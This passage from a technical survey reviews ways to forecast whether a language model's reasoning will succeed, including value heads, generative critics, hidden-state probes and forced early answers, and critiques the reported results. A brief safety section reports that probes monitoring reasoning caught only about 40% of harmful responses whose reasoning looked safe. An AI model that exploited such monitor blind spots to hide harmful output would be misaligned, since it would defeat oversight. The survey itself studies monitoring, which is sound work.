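Wang and colleagues report that scoring takes 0.024% as much computation as generation, but they count the value model's work on only four tokens per trace. A separate model has to process every token of a block before it can score the last one. A value model with 1.5 billion parameters therefore uses about as many arithmetic operations to read a trace as a policy of the same size uses to write it, although reading many tokens in parallel is much faster than writing them one by one. With the same total number of operations, majority voting could use about twice as many traces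 from the 1.5-billion-parameter policy, the smallest, but only about 11% more from the 14-billion-parameter policy.

### TRUST

In October 2026, *When Reasoning Helps Action* applied a token-level value head to robot and driving policies. TRUST, a separate vision-language model, receives the camera images and the reasoning so far. It predicts whether the finished reasoning will describe the scene correctly and propose a suitable action, not whether the robot will then succeed.

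For a driving policy, TRUST agreed with the judging model on 88.9% of 730 unseen traces. Calling every trace correct would have scored 75.9%. TRUST flagged 86.4% of the incorrect traces and 10.3% of the correct ones, so about 27% of its flags were false alarms. For a policy that controls a robot arm, agreement was 85.4%, compared with 57.2% for calling every trace correct. These figures do not measure how early in a trace the warning comes. When a different model judged a random sample of 100 driving scenes, TRUST caught 71.2% of the incorrect traces, so some of the 86.4% may be specific to how the first model judged traces.

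To steer the reasoning, TRUST scores the policy's ten most probable next tokens whenever its forecast falls below a threshold, and shifts probability towards those with higher forecasts. In driving, this raised the share of correct reasoning from 75.9% to 90.0%. Using the same value model to pick the best of four finished traces took about the same time and reached 85.9%. On the 300 driving scenes where the unsteered policy strayed furthest from the reference route, the collision rate fell from 15.3% to 10.7%. With the robot arm, steering raised the accuracy of statements about whether the gripper held an object from 69.3% to 90.2%, but task success hardly changed, at 78.3% compared with 78.9%. That policy's gripper movements often contradicted the plan stated in its reasoning, so better reasoning had little effect on its actions.

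### A critic that reasons before it scores

A value head returns its forecast after one pass through a fixed number of layers. Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, argue that one pass may be too little computation. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Call P the class of problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the size of the input. For any problem in P, an earlier theorem constructs a decision process whose values encode the answer. Computing values can therefore be as hard as the hardest problems in P.
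2. A transformer (the architecture of current language models) with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can compute, in one pass, only functions in a class called TC⁰. These are functions that circuits of fixed depth can compute, with many operations side by side but few in sequence.
3. Most theorists believe that TC⁰ is smaller than P, though nobody has proved it. If so, there are value functions that no such transformer can compute in one pass, and adding parameters without adding depth does not help.
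4. A transformer that first writes out polynomially many tokens of reasoning can compute everything in P.

To test whether size helps in practice, Shan and colleagues froze a policy, Qwen3-8B-Base, and trained ordinary critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict its success. At each of 14,190 prefixes, they measured the squared error between a critic's prediction and the policy's success rate over 16 rollouts. The errors were similar at every critic size, but results varied widely across ten training runs of same-sized critics that differed only in random seed.

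Their alternative, GenAC, keeps the language model's usual output layer. The critic receives the problem and the partial solution, writes about 300 tokens of reasoning, and ends with a whole number from 0 to 10, which the program divides by 10. Because V depends on the policy, the prompt also includes the policy's size and recent average success rate (for example, an 8B model that succeeds 29% of the time). The critic's instructions are to judge the difficulty of the problem, infer the policy's ability from the partial solution, and look for progress, errors or confusion.

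Shan and colleagues first fine-tuned the critic on reasoning written by GPT-5, then trained it by reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 − (r − v)², where v is the forecast and r is 1 if the trace succeeded and 0 if not. This is one minus the Brier score on a single trace, so apart from rounding, the best forecast is V. The errors at each stage, with and without the description of the policy, were:

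| Critic | With description | Without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, prompted only | 0.129 | 0.164 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, prompted only | 0.299 | 0.308 |
| After fine-tuning on GPT-5's reasoning | 0.137 | 0.164 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.051 | 0.058 |

The untrained 8-billion-parameter model did worse than always answering 0.5, which can never give a squared error above 0.25. GPT-5 predicted the policy's success poorly, even though it is far better at mathematics than the policy. The trained critic's squared error of 0.051 corresponds to a typical miss of about 0.23. Some of that error comes from noise in the test labels, since with 16 rollouts even an exact forecast of V would have an expected squared error of up to 0.016.

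To test ranking, Shan and colleagues gave the critics several candidate next segments and checked whether each critic gave its top score to the one with the best rollout rate. With eight candidates, GenAC succeeded 33.2% of the time and the ordinary critic 20.4%, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Even an exact forecaster would score below 100%, because 32 rollouts per candidate are too few to reliably separate candidates with similar values.

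The errors on other data sets were:

| Test data | Ordinary critic | GenAC | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR (as in training) | 0.0666 | 0.0531 | 20.3% |
| MATH500 (easier mathematics) | 0.1311 | 0.0796 | 39.3% |
| AIME 2024 (harder mathematics) | 0.0524 | 0.0249 | 52.5% |
| GPQA (science questions) | 0.0583 | 0.0300 | 48.5% |

Shan and colleagues conclude that GenAC's advantage grows with distance from the training data. The percentage reductions roughly fit this pattern, but the largest absolute reduction is on MATH500, which they class as only a mild shift. The description of the policy may also matter more on unfamiliar data, because it includes the policy's average success rate, which the ordinary critic does not receive.

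The gains were small in reinforcement learning, where the critic's forecast serves only as a baseline and is harder to exploit than a reward. In a single run, the policy trained with GenAC averaged 51.9% on six mathematics benchmarks. Three runs with an ordinary critic averaged 50.9%, and the best reached 51.2%. By the paper's estimate, GenAC needs 2.1 times as much computation per iteration as standard PPO, the usual algorithm with a critic, and 3.8 times as much as GRPO, which has no critic. This estimate assumes that the critic processes each trace once and reuses that computation for all its scores.

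### How far the complexity argument goes

The theorem shows that some value functions are hard to compute exactly, but most values could still be easy to estimate. Suppose that 1% of prefixes contained a calculation so hard that a critic could do no better than answer 0.5. Those prefixes would add at most 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.0025 to the mean squared error, compared with the ordinary critic's total of 0.0666. The theorem doesn't establish how common such prefixes are in mathematics traces. The limit on transformers also concerns inputs that grow without bound, so it doesn't determine what a large model can do with traces of up to 8,192 tokens.

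A prefix also contains much of the sequential work already. A critic can notice that 25 + 2·3 has the wrong sign just by comparing two adjacent lines of the running example. One pass is less likely to be enough when the outcome depends on work that the policy has not yet written. But GenAC's critic cannot do all of that work either, because it writes at most 1,024 tokens and the policy may need thousands more to finish. Shan and colleagues acknowledge this gap between practice and the theory, which allows reasoning of polynomial length.

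The theory could explain why errors stayed flat across model sizes, but so could trouble in training or a shortage of data. The wide variation between runs suggests trouble in training, because a limit on what an architecture can represent does not depend on the random seed. The critics learned from 12,800 problems, and if the variety of problems limits accuracy, extra parameters will not help much.

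GenAC improved with size and varied much less between runs, so it clearly solves some of the difficulty. But it differs from an ordinary critic in several ways. The fine-tuning on GPT-5's reasoning and the description of the policy cannot explain most of the gain in accuracy, because the error rose only to 0.056 without the former and 0.058 without the latter. The remaining differences are that GenAC reasons before scoring, keeps the original output layer, and is trained by reinforcement learning. Testing a critic that has the same output layer and training but scores immediately would show how much the reasoning contributes. Without that comparison, the experiments are stronger evidence for generative critics as a method than for the explanation from complexity theory.

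### What speaks for each design

A value head is the sensible default when forecasts have to be frequent or fast, because it generates no extra text. It can be trained by giving every prefix the correctness label of its chain's final answer. Value-Guided Search and TRUST show that its forecasts are good enough to improve a policy's output. Its main weakness is that its scores become less useful as the policy changes.

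A generative critic makes sense when forecasts are few and each one matters. Scoring a 10,000-token trace ten times would take about 3,000 tokens of critic reasoning, compared with 880,000 tokens for 16 rollouts at each of the ten prefixes. Scoring it every 120 tokens, the average spacing in GenAC's training, would take about 25,000 tokens, more than the trace itself. The critic's reasons can also help a person check a low score, although they may not reflect how the critic reached it. GenAC's results come from traces of at most 8,192 tokens, so its accuracy on much longer ones is unknown.

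PRMs trained on step validity suit tasks such as proofs, where the argument has to be right as well as the answer. They can locate the first mistake, which a value model may not flag if the policy usually recovers from it.

Prompting an existing model avoids training, but GPT-5's error of 0.129 is a reason not to use its answers as probabilities. Such models may be better at comparing options than at estimating probabilities. In *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), one model chose among four or eight actions proposed by another at each turn, which raised accuracy on long computer-terminal tasks by 5–10%. The choosing models were stronger than the models they guided, which may account for much of the gain. *Spend Less, Reason Better* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) has a model score how much each step of its own work adds, because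 models tend to be overconfident when they rate their progress in absolute terms. Both methods help a system decide which branch to pursue, but neither gives the probability of success, which an operator needs to decide whether to continue any branch.

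## Reading the prediction from the model's own activations

A separate value model has to read every token that the policy writes. A probe instead reuses the computation that the policy has already done on those tokens. At each token, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model computes a hidden state of 4,096 numbers in each layer. A probe that takes a weighted sum of one such state has only 4,097 parameters and adds almost no computation to generation. However, an operator has to train a new probe for each policy and needs access to the policy's activations, which providers of proprietary models rarely give.

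### Building a probe

1. Generate traces, save the hidden states, and label each prefix with its copied final label or its rollout rate.
2. Split the problems into training, validation and test sets before doing anything else. Neighbouring prefixes of one trace have similar hidden states and often the same label, so a probe can score well on the second by having memorised the first. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) divides its questions into five groups and scores each group with a probe fitted to the other four.
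3. Choose a layer on the validation problems. Afzal, Chechik and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing Before Saying*, trained a probe on every layer of Llama-3.1-8B, and layers 14 and 16 were among the best five on all three of their data sets.
4. Choose which tokens to read. One token can be enough at a natural stopping point, such as the end of the question. Elsewhere, pool the states of many tokens by taking their average, their maximum or a weighted sum with learned weights.
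5. Reduce the number of inputs if there are few problems. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) joins the states of three tokens into 10,752 numbers and compresses them to 128 with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which the data vary most. These directions may miss the information about correctness, so it is worth comparing the result with a probe that uses every input.
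6. Fit the probe, starting with logistic regression, and use a small neural network only if it does better on the validation problems.

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, show why the fourth step matters. Their probes read the activations of two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, partway through a trace and predict which of four options the model will choose as its final answer, whether or not that option is correct. Linear probes on single tokens performed near chance, but probes with learned weights over all the tokens so far succeeded.

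A logistic regression probe has the same form as the value head described earlier, but the policy's weights stay fixed. Let h̃ be a hidden state, standardised so that each of its numbers has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over the training set. The probe's output is again σ(w·h̃ + b), and training minimises the average log loss plus a penalty, $\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$. The penalty discourages the large weights that would let a probe with thousands of inputs fit a small training set by chance. λ is chosen using the validation problems.

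Many researchers also balance the classes, by resampling or by giving the rarer label more weight, which distorts the probabilities. If correct cases have c times the weight of incorrect ones, the optimal output at a prefix with continuation value V is cV/(cV + 1 − V). When 80% of traces succeed, balancing means c = 0.25, and a prefix with V = 0.8 gets an output of 0.5. The order of the prefixes doesn't change, so the AUROC of an optimal probe is unaffected, and the formula V = f/(f + c(1 − f)) converts its output f back to the probability.

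### Judging an answer already stated

The probe in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (April 2025) predicts whether each candidate answer within a trace is right. Zhang and colleagues split the trace into chunks, starting a new one wherever a paragraph contained a phrase such as "wait", "alternatively" or "double-check", and joined any chunk without an answer to a neighbour that had one. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash checked the answers against the answer key. The probe takes the last layer's hidden state at the chunk's last token and outputs the probability that the chunk's answer is right. It has at most 32 hidden units, and for many data sets the best version was linear.

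Judging the answer in a chunk is easier than forecasting, because the chunk's text already determines whether that answer is right. A perfect judge would therefore have a Brier score of zero, while even a perfect forecaster usually can't reach zero, because the policy may or may not make mistakes in the reasoning it has yet to generate.

The next table gives AUROC and then ECE for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. GSM8K contains grade-school word problems, MATH contains competition problems, and KnowLogic contains multiple-choice logic questions.

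| Probe's training data | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82, 0.05 | 0.80, 0.08 | 0.69, 0.25 | 0.56, 0.10 |
| MATH | 0.83, 0.04 | 0.84, 0.03 | 0.76, 0.28 | 0.63, 0.08 |
| KnowLogic | 0.77, 0.17 | 0.74, 0.19 | 0.81, 0.31 | 0.67, 0.07 |

The probes transfer well between GSM8K and MATH. On AIME, they keep some of their ranking ability but are poorly calibrated. The KnowLogic probe ranks AIME answers as well as a probe trained on AIME (AUROC 0.80), but its probabilities are off by 0.31 on average. AIME has only 30 test problems, so these figures are rough.

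Zhang and colleagues describe the probes as highly calibrated, with an ECE below 0.1, but their results for six models on four data sets range from 0.01 to 0.14, and three of the 24 exceed 0.10. A weak probe can also have a low ECE. For the Llama model on KnowLogic, the probe's Brier score is 0.23. About 44% of the answers in the training traces are right, and if the test set is similar, a probe that always predicted 0.44 would score 0.246, only slightly worse.

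Zhang and colleagues saved tokens by stopping the Llama model at the first answer whose probe score passed a threshold and taking that answer as final. On about 500 MATH problems, a threshold of 0.85 cut tokens by 24% and gave 88.2% accuracy, compared with 88.6% for full traces, a difference of about two problems. A threshold of 0.9 cut tokens by 19% with no loss of accuracy. Stopping after a fixed number of answers gave about 82.5% accuracy, compared with 87.4% for the probe at the same token count.

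In an experiment closer to forecasting, the probe read hidden states at earlier paragraphs of a chunk and predicted whether the next answer would be right. Its accuracy was 65% a tenth of the way through the chunk and 69% at the midpoint, and it peaked at 79%. About 77% of the answers in the training traces were right, so always predicting "right" would score about 77% on similar test traces, close to the probe's peak and above its earlier scores. AUROC, which such guessing doesn't improve, also rose as the answer approached, so the hidden states seem to contain some advance information about whether the answer will be right. But the probe predicts only the correctness of the next answer in the trace, which the model may later abandon.

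### Forecasting before the first token

Afzal and colleagues predicted correctness at the earliest possible point, before the model had written anything. They gave Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B problems from three mathematics collections and saved the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. A small neural network then used that state to predict whether the finished solution would be correct. For each model and collection, they trained the network on 10,000 problems and tested it on 1,000, half of which the language model had solved, so guessing would be 50% accurate.

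For comparison, they gave a classifier of the same kind the output of BERT, a much smaller language model that reads only the text. They repeated both predictions as the model wrote more of the solution. The table gives the accuracy before the first token and after the last.

| Model and problems | BERT, before | Probe, before | BERT, after | Probe, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, AQuA (algebra) | 53.5% | 60.0% | 50.6% | 69.4% |
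| Llama, Olympiad | 69.1% | 76.4% | 66.9% | 75.9% |
| Llama, Cn-k12 (Chinese school exams) | 66.2% | 69.1% | 62.4% | 70.9% |
| Mistral, AQuA | 60.1% | 64.7% | 71.8% | 80.2% |
| Mistral, Olympiad | 68.8% | 71.8% | 69.6% | 75.9% |
| Mistral, Cn-k12 | 65.5% | 67.1% | 68.5% | 71.4% |

The probe is more accurate in every comparison, but its lead before the first token ranges from 1.6 to 7.3 points. Each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so chance could explain the smallest gaps. The probe's accuracies may also be slightly too high, because Afzal and colleagues appear to have chosen the best layer by its accuracy on the test problems.

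Most of what the probe predicts before the first token can be predicted from the question's text alone. On Olympiad problems, BERT achieves 19.1 of the probe's 26.4 points above chance. Afzal and colleagues take the remainder as evidence that the model's activations encode information about its coming calculations. But an 8-billion-parameter model represents a mathematics question in more detail than BERT does, so a simpler explanation is that activations from any model of that size might allow an equally good estimate of difficulty. Giving the classifier a different large model's activations on the same question would help separate the two explanations. Later sections discuss controls for difficulty.

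Two features of the set-up limit what it can show about long reasoning. Afzal and colleagues had the model always choose the most probable token, so it could produce only one solution to each problem and V was exactly 0 or 1. They also capped solutions at 512 tokens. A solution cut off before its answer can't be right, so the probe may have partly predicted the solution's length.

Using more of the solution did not always improve the predictions. With Llama, prediction accuracy on Olympiad problems was the same at the end of the solution as at the start, within sampling error. With Mistral on AQuA, both classifiers improved greatly. Mistral's wrong solutions there often end with a statement that none of the options fits, which BERT can detect from the words.

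### A small transformer that checks steps

In *ReProbe* (2025, published at ACL 2026), Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues trained a probe to do the work of a PRM. It estimates whether the latest step is correct, so its target is validity rather than V. The probe compresses the hidden states from all layers at each token, passes them through a single transformer layer, averages the results over the tokens of the step, and converts the average into a probability. It has fewer than 10 million parameters, while the PRMs in the comparison have up to 810 times as many.

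The training data are 32,000 solutions to 10,800 problems. A language model with access to the reference answer labelled each step. In one version this model was DeepSeek-R1, and in the other it was the model that had written the solution. Neither version needs rollouts. Training took about four GPU-hours.

The main test is finding wrong steps in solutions by Qwen3-8B. Ni and colleagues report the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises what share of the flagged steps are wrong as the probe flags more steps. Chance level equals the share of all steps that are wrong, so it differs between columns.

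| Scorer | Mathematics | Planning and general questions |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.129 | 0.368 |
| Token probabilities | 0.174 | 0.418 |
| Math-Shepherd PRM, 7B | 0.311 | 0.536 |
| Qwen2.5-Math PRM, 7B | 0.514 | 0.595 |
| Probe, DeepSeek-R1 labels | 0.488 | 0.639 |
| Probe, Qwen3-8B labels | 0.498 | 0.667 |

The probe nearly matches the best PRM on mathematics, which the PRMs were built for, and beats it elsewhere. DeepSeek-R1 supplied both the probe's training labels and the test labels, which might have favoured the probe. But the probe trained on Qwen3-8B's own labels did at least as well, so this can't be the main reason for the result.

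Replacing the transformer layer with a linear probe on single tokens lowered the average over all eight data sets from 0.582 to 0.458. Ni and colleagues found that the token that mattered most to the probe was the last token of the step in about 40% of cases, and often a full stop. It was "Wait" in 2.5% of steps.

The probes' advantage is smaller when they are used to choose among finished solutions. With 5 or 10 solutions per problem, the best probe reached an average accuracy of 62.8% and the best PRM 61.5%, compared with 59.8% for a single attempt. In a step-by-step search like the one Yu and colleagues used, the probe reached 76.6% and the PRM 71.6%.

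These results come from short solutions with one step per line. Ni and colleagues also tested models in their native reasoning mode, treating each sentence as a step, with mixed results. The probe was slightly better than the PRMs at finding wrong steps for Qwen3-1.7B but worse than the best PRM for Qwen3-32B. Using the probe to choose among ten traces from Qwen3-1.7B gave an average accuracy of 60.6%, the same as choosing by token probability and below the 63.0% of the best PRM. The probe's training traces in this mode stopped at 1,024 tokens, so they included little long reasoning.

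### Using the whole series of scores

A probe can produce a score at every token, and the way those scores change may contain information that the last score lacks. Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, tested this on seven reasoning models with 4 to 32 billion parameters.

At each token i and layer l, a small network φ turns the hidden state into a list of features. The probe keeps the largest value that each feature has reached so far,

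$$u_t^l=\max_{i\le t}\varphi_l(h_i^l),$$

computes a score from these maxima in every second layer of roughly the upper two thirds of the model, and combines the layers' scores into one probability. A static probe uses only the final probability. The trajectory method summarises the whole series by its average, slope, variance, largest fall and dozens of other statistics, and gives these to a random forest, a classifier that averages many decision trees.

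**Mathematics.** The probes were trained on ProcessBench, a set of solutions in which people marked the errors, then tested on predicting whether the model's own final answer would be right. The static probes had AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76 on MATH and 0.31 to 0.76 on GSM8K, where the lowest score is well below chance. The mismatch between the training task and the test may partly explain the weak results.

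Trajectory statistics helped when the random forest trained on similar problems. When Chrabąszcz and colleagues held out each of the seven MATH topics in turn, adding these statistics raised the AUROC by an average of 0.063, with gains in 38 of 49 combinations of model and topic. The five Qwen and Llama models showed no gain when the forest trained on GSM8K and was tested on MATH, or the reverse. The two Gemma models gained 0.243 and 0.566 on GSM8K, where their static probes were weakest.

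Much of that last improvement could come from the extra training. Unlike the static probe, the random forest is trained on traces labelled by their actual outcomes. From those labels it can learn that a score predicts the opposite of what it should, and reversing such a score is enough to turn an AUROC of 0.31 into 0.69. A fairer baseline would fit a classifier to the final score alone, using the same labels.

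**Safety.** The task was to predict from the reasoning whether the model's response would be harmful. On the WildGuard test set, probes that took the maximum over tokens averaged an AUROC of 0.925, versus 0.720 for probes that read only the last token. Trajectory statistics again helped most where the static probe was weak, raising AUROC by an average of 0.217 in the 34 cases where the static probe scored below 0.70. At a 5% false-alarm rate, both methods caught only about 40% of the cases that matter most for oversight, in which the reasoning looked safe but the response was harmful.

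The strong safety results therefore don't show how well a probe will predict mathematical errors. The ten statistics most useful for safety also included none of the ten most useful for mathematics, where irregular movement in the score was the main sign of a coming error.

### What a successful probe establishes

A high AUROC on unseen problems shows that a probe can extract information about the outcome from the activations, which is enough for an operator who only wants a forecast. The probe's accuracy can't establish that this information affects what the model writes next, though papers on probes often suggest it does by concluding that the model knows whether it is right.

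One reason is that the probe may compute part of the prediction itself. Activations encode the text, so a large enough probe could learn to check the arithmetic, much as a value model does. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* uses linear probes for this reason. The probes of Chrabąszcz and colleagues have 46 to 86 million parameters, so it is less clear how much of the prediction was already in the model's activations.

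A more direct test is to change the activations and see whether the reasoning changes. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-million-parameter model on a number puzzle in which it combines six numbers to reach a target and can backtrack from dead ends. By the end of a trace, linear probes predicted whether the final answer would be correct with an AUROC of about 0.94. A linear probe's weights define a direction in activation space, and moving the hidden state along it raises the probe's predicted chance of success. Nwadike and colleagues pushed the model's activations along such directions while it worked, and also along directions found in two other ways, but none of these methods consistently improved the reasoning.

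This shows that a signal can be readable from a model's activations without being useful for controlling the model. The signal may still affect later computation in a way that adding a fixed vector can't reproduce. The model is also thousands of times smaller than the ones in the other experiments.

The token savings found by Zhang and colleagues are weaker evidence on the same question. Zhang and colleagues argue that a model that keeps reasoning after its probe score is high must be failing to use the information it encodes. But the model may have learned to recheck its answers regardless of how confident it is, since most training rewards accuracy more than brevity.

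In *What Am I Missing?*, Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2026) tried to use the prediction to correct reasoning in progress. A model paused partway through a problem and wrote a question about its own reasoning. A probe read the hidden states before and after the question and predicted how often continuations would succeed. When the prediction was low, a second model, usually another copy of the first, answered the question, and the first model rewrote the step. The probe's predictions were informative, and accuracy fell as the spread between its scores for different questions grew. But the interventions were as likely to ruin a correct trace as to fix a failing one.

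## Predicting without a trained predictor

Value models and probes must be trained on labelled traces. An operator without labels can still check each token's probability, make the model answer early, or regenerate part of the trace and see whether the answer changes. The table shows how much extra text each method generates for one 10,000-token trace, with ordinary rollouts for comparison.

| Method | Extra tokens generated |
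|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0 |
| One-letter forced answer every 1,000 tokens | 10 |
| Forced answer of up to 48 tokens, every 512 tokens | up to 912 |
| Forced answer of up to 48 tokens after every sentence (25 tokens each) | up to 19,200 |
| Regenerating the last quarter of the trace once | about 2,500 |
| 16 rollouts from each of ten prefixes | 880,000 |

These counts assume that the operator can reuse the model's stored computation for the prefix. If the operator has to resubmit the text each time, the model must read it again, which adds 55,000 tokens for ten evenly spaced prefixes.

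### Forced answers

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced this method, which they called early answering, in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* to test whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer. They gave a 175-billion-parameter assistant eight sets of multiple-choice questions and collected its reasoning, which averaged only four sentences. They then cut the reasoning off after each sentence, asked for the most likely answer, and compared it with the model's answer after the complete reasoning.

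The reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of fairly easy science questions, but more than 60% of the time on the algebra problems of AQuA. The changes did not always improve the answers. Early answers differed from final ones second most often on LogiQA, a set of logic questions, yet reasoning raised accuracy there by only about one percentage point.

With current reasoning models, the procedure is:

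1. Pause the trace at a prefix.
2. Insert the marker that closes the reasoning block, sometimes after a sentence saying that time is short.
3. Add the opening words of an answer, so that the next token has to be part of the answer itself.
4. Read the probability of each option, or let the model write a short answer.
5. Discard this branch, resume the original trace, and repeat at the next prefix.

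This produces a sequence of answers, each with a probability that reflects the model's confidence in the answer it would give at that point. The probability is therefore evidence about whether the model is ready to answer, and only indirectly about V.

The format of a forced answer can distort the result. *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues, 2026) found that Qwen3-8B's forced answers became less accurate between 90% of the trace and the end. In 27% of its traces, the model had used the notation for a boxed answer, which pushed its forced answers towards option A. Comparing an answer forced after the complete trace with the model's unprompted answer is a useful check. *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?* (Carlon, Ginis and Algaba, 2026) found 98.3% to 100% agreement between the two.

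### How soon the answers settle

In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) forced Qwen3 models with 4 to 30 billion parameters and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B to answer after every sentence of reasoning. In the running example, eight successive forced answers might be 19, 19, 19, 31, 19, 31, 31, 31. The answer switches three times, but the first 31 lasts for only one sentence. To remove such brief flips, the researchers accept a new answer only after it has appeared k times in a row. With k = 2, the smoothed sequence is 19 six times and then 31 twice, so it has only one switch, which appears one sentence late.

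The results for Qwen3-4B differ greatly by task:

| Task | Answer never changed | Switches per trace | After smoothing | Reasoning after the last switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 58.6% | 3.59 | 0.61 | 35.7% |
| Numeric answer (mathematics) | 19.4% | 7.15 | 1.64 | 42.6% |
| Writing a search query | 53.5% | 0.85 | 0.41 | 64.7% |
| Choosing a software tool | 97.7% | 0.21 | 0.02 | 41.3% |

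The last column seems to cover only traces whose answer changed, because the figure for choosing a tool would otherwise be close to 100%. Datta and colleagues emphasise that the answer changes in only 32% of queries on average. That average combines tool choices, which almost never change, with mathematics problems, where about 81% of traces change their answer at least once. On three harder benchmarks, 32% to 67% of the reasoning came after the last switch. But nobody can identify the last switch until the trace has ended, so these figures are an upper limit on what an operator could save by stopping early.

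Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found that a model's confidence tends to jump at a single sentence. In GPT-OSS-20B's traces on MATH-500, the largest rise in confidence from one sentence was typically 4.6 times the next largest. Across four benchmarks, the jump came 43% to 68% of the way through GPT-OSS-20B's traces and 13% to 23% of the way through those of Google's Gemma 4. However, Scalena and colleagues kept only traces in which reasoning raised the probability of the correct answer by at least 0.5, and dropped questions the model could answer correctly without reasoning. This selection favours large jumps and removes almost every trace that ends in a wrong answer.

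They describe the text after the jump as having little or no effect on the answer, but their own test suggests it has some. When they altered half the numbers after the jump in GPT-OSS-20B's traces on AIME 2025, 28% of the answers changed, compared with 73% when they removed that text and altered half the numbers before the jump.

Other experiments show answers forming gradually. In *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), among trials that ended correctly, the model could give the right answer after the first step less than 5% of the time, and accuracy then rose steadily. Ballon and colleagues made three Qwen3 models and two GPT-OSS models answer after each tenth of the reasoning trace. On GPQA Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose from 31–42% without reasoning to 49–73% with the full trace. On MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions with up to ten options each, it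 rose from 40–50% to 61–79%. Accuracy rose fastest in the last 40% of the trace. Reasoning copied from a different question and cut to the same length changed accuracy by between −18 and +3 points, so the gains depended on the reasoning's content about the question.

These findings are compatible because a model can answer some questions from memory but has to work others out. How early its answer settles on recall questions is therefore a poor guide to how early it will settle in a mathematics trace.

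Percentages of a trace are also hard to use during generation, because an operator watching a trace at 3,000 tokens doesn't know whether that is 30% of it or 90%. Plotting accuracy against the number of tokens avoids this problem, but measured accuracy can then fall even when further reasoning helps. Zhou and colleagues forced answers every 512 tokens on MATH-500 problems. Between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, accuracy among the 1.5-billion-parameter model's unfinished traces fell by 8.3 points, although the traces that kept running improved by 8.5 points. The average fell because other traces finished, most of them correctly, and removing them lowered it by 16.8 points.

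### A settled answer can be wrong

Datta and colleagues compare each forced answer with the model's final answer, so a trace that settles on 31 in the running example looks the same as one that settles on 19. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) notes the same limitation in its measure of when a model's preference stabilizes. In *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model answered multiple-choice questions about images. In 33.8% of its errors, the wrong option already led by the midpoint of the reasoning and stayed ahead.

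Settling can still help predict correctness if correct traces settle sooner than incorrect ones. In an invented example, 70% of traces end correctly, and by the midpoint 80% of the correct traces and 34% of the incorrect ones have settled. A trace that has settled by then has an 85% chance of being correct (0.56/0.662), and one that hasn't has a 41% chance. If correct and incorrect traces settled at the same rate, the chance would be 70% for both. An operator therefore needs some graded traces to find out how well settling predicts correctness for a particular model and task.

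High confidence has the same limitation. In most of the models that Ballon and colleagues tested, confidence in the forced answer rose during reasoning whether the answer was correct or not. Early in the trace, confidence was 5 to 15 points higher for correct answers on GPQA Diamond and 10 to 30 points higher on MMLU-Pro, but the gap had almost disappeared by the end. Confidence may therefore distinguish right answers from wrong ones better early in the trace than late, although the late answers are more accurate. Early confidence can still mislead, because Carlon and colleagues found that when an early answer is wrong, the model often concentrates probability on it anyway. On 7% to 11% of GPQA Diamond questions, the model answered correctly without reasoning but incorrectly with it.

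A forced answer can also be wrong while V is high. In the earlier experiment where Zhou and colleagues inserted a wrong answer into the reasoning, the model repeated that answer 64.4% of the time when forced to respond at once, but ended on it only 5.0% of the time when it continued reasoning. *The Last Word Often Wins* suggests this happens because a model reading finished reasoning tends to copy the answer stated there instead of checking the steps.

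Ballon and colleagues found a similar gap when they took GPQA Diamond prefixes that had led one model to a wrong forced answer and gave them to a second, usually stronger model. With the first 20% of the trace, the second model was right 21% to 34% of the time if it answered at once and 43% to 68% of the time if it could reason further. With the first 80%, the ranges were 16% to 25% and 26% to 50%. Abandoning a trace because its current answer looks wrong would therefore discard many that could still lead to a correct answer. Stopping when successive answers agree is also risky. In a replay by Zhou and colleagues, it cut accuracy from 77.3% to 65.5%.

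### Reasoning Theater

Boppana and colleagues compared their probe, which pools the activations of all the tokens so far, with two other ways of predicting which option DeepSeek-R1 or GPT-OSS 120B will choose:

- A forced answer closed the reasoning and took the probabilities of the four options.
- Gemini 2.5 Flash read the text so far and named the option the model seemed to be heading for, or declined to name one. Its instructions told it not to solve the question itself.

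The probes were trained on MMLU-Redux, a cleaned-up set of general-knowledge questions, and tested on 528 held-out MMLU-Redux questions and 157 from GPQA Diamond. Averaged over all positions in the trace, DeepSeek-R1's best probe predicted the eventual answer 88% of the time on MMLU-Redux and 68% on GPQA Diamond. For GPT-OSS, the figure on GPQA Diamond was 51%.

On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answer were highly accurate from the start, while the reader caught up only as the trace went on. On GPQA Diamond, all three started much lower and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues compared the reader with the other methods by measuring the gap between the slopes of their accuracy curves. A gap near zero means that the coming answer became clear from the text about as fast as the other method could detect it.

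| Model and questions | Probe compared with reader | Forced answer compared with reader |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
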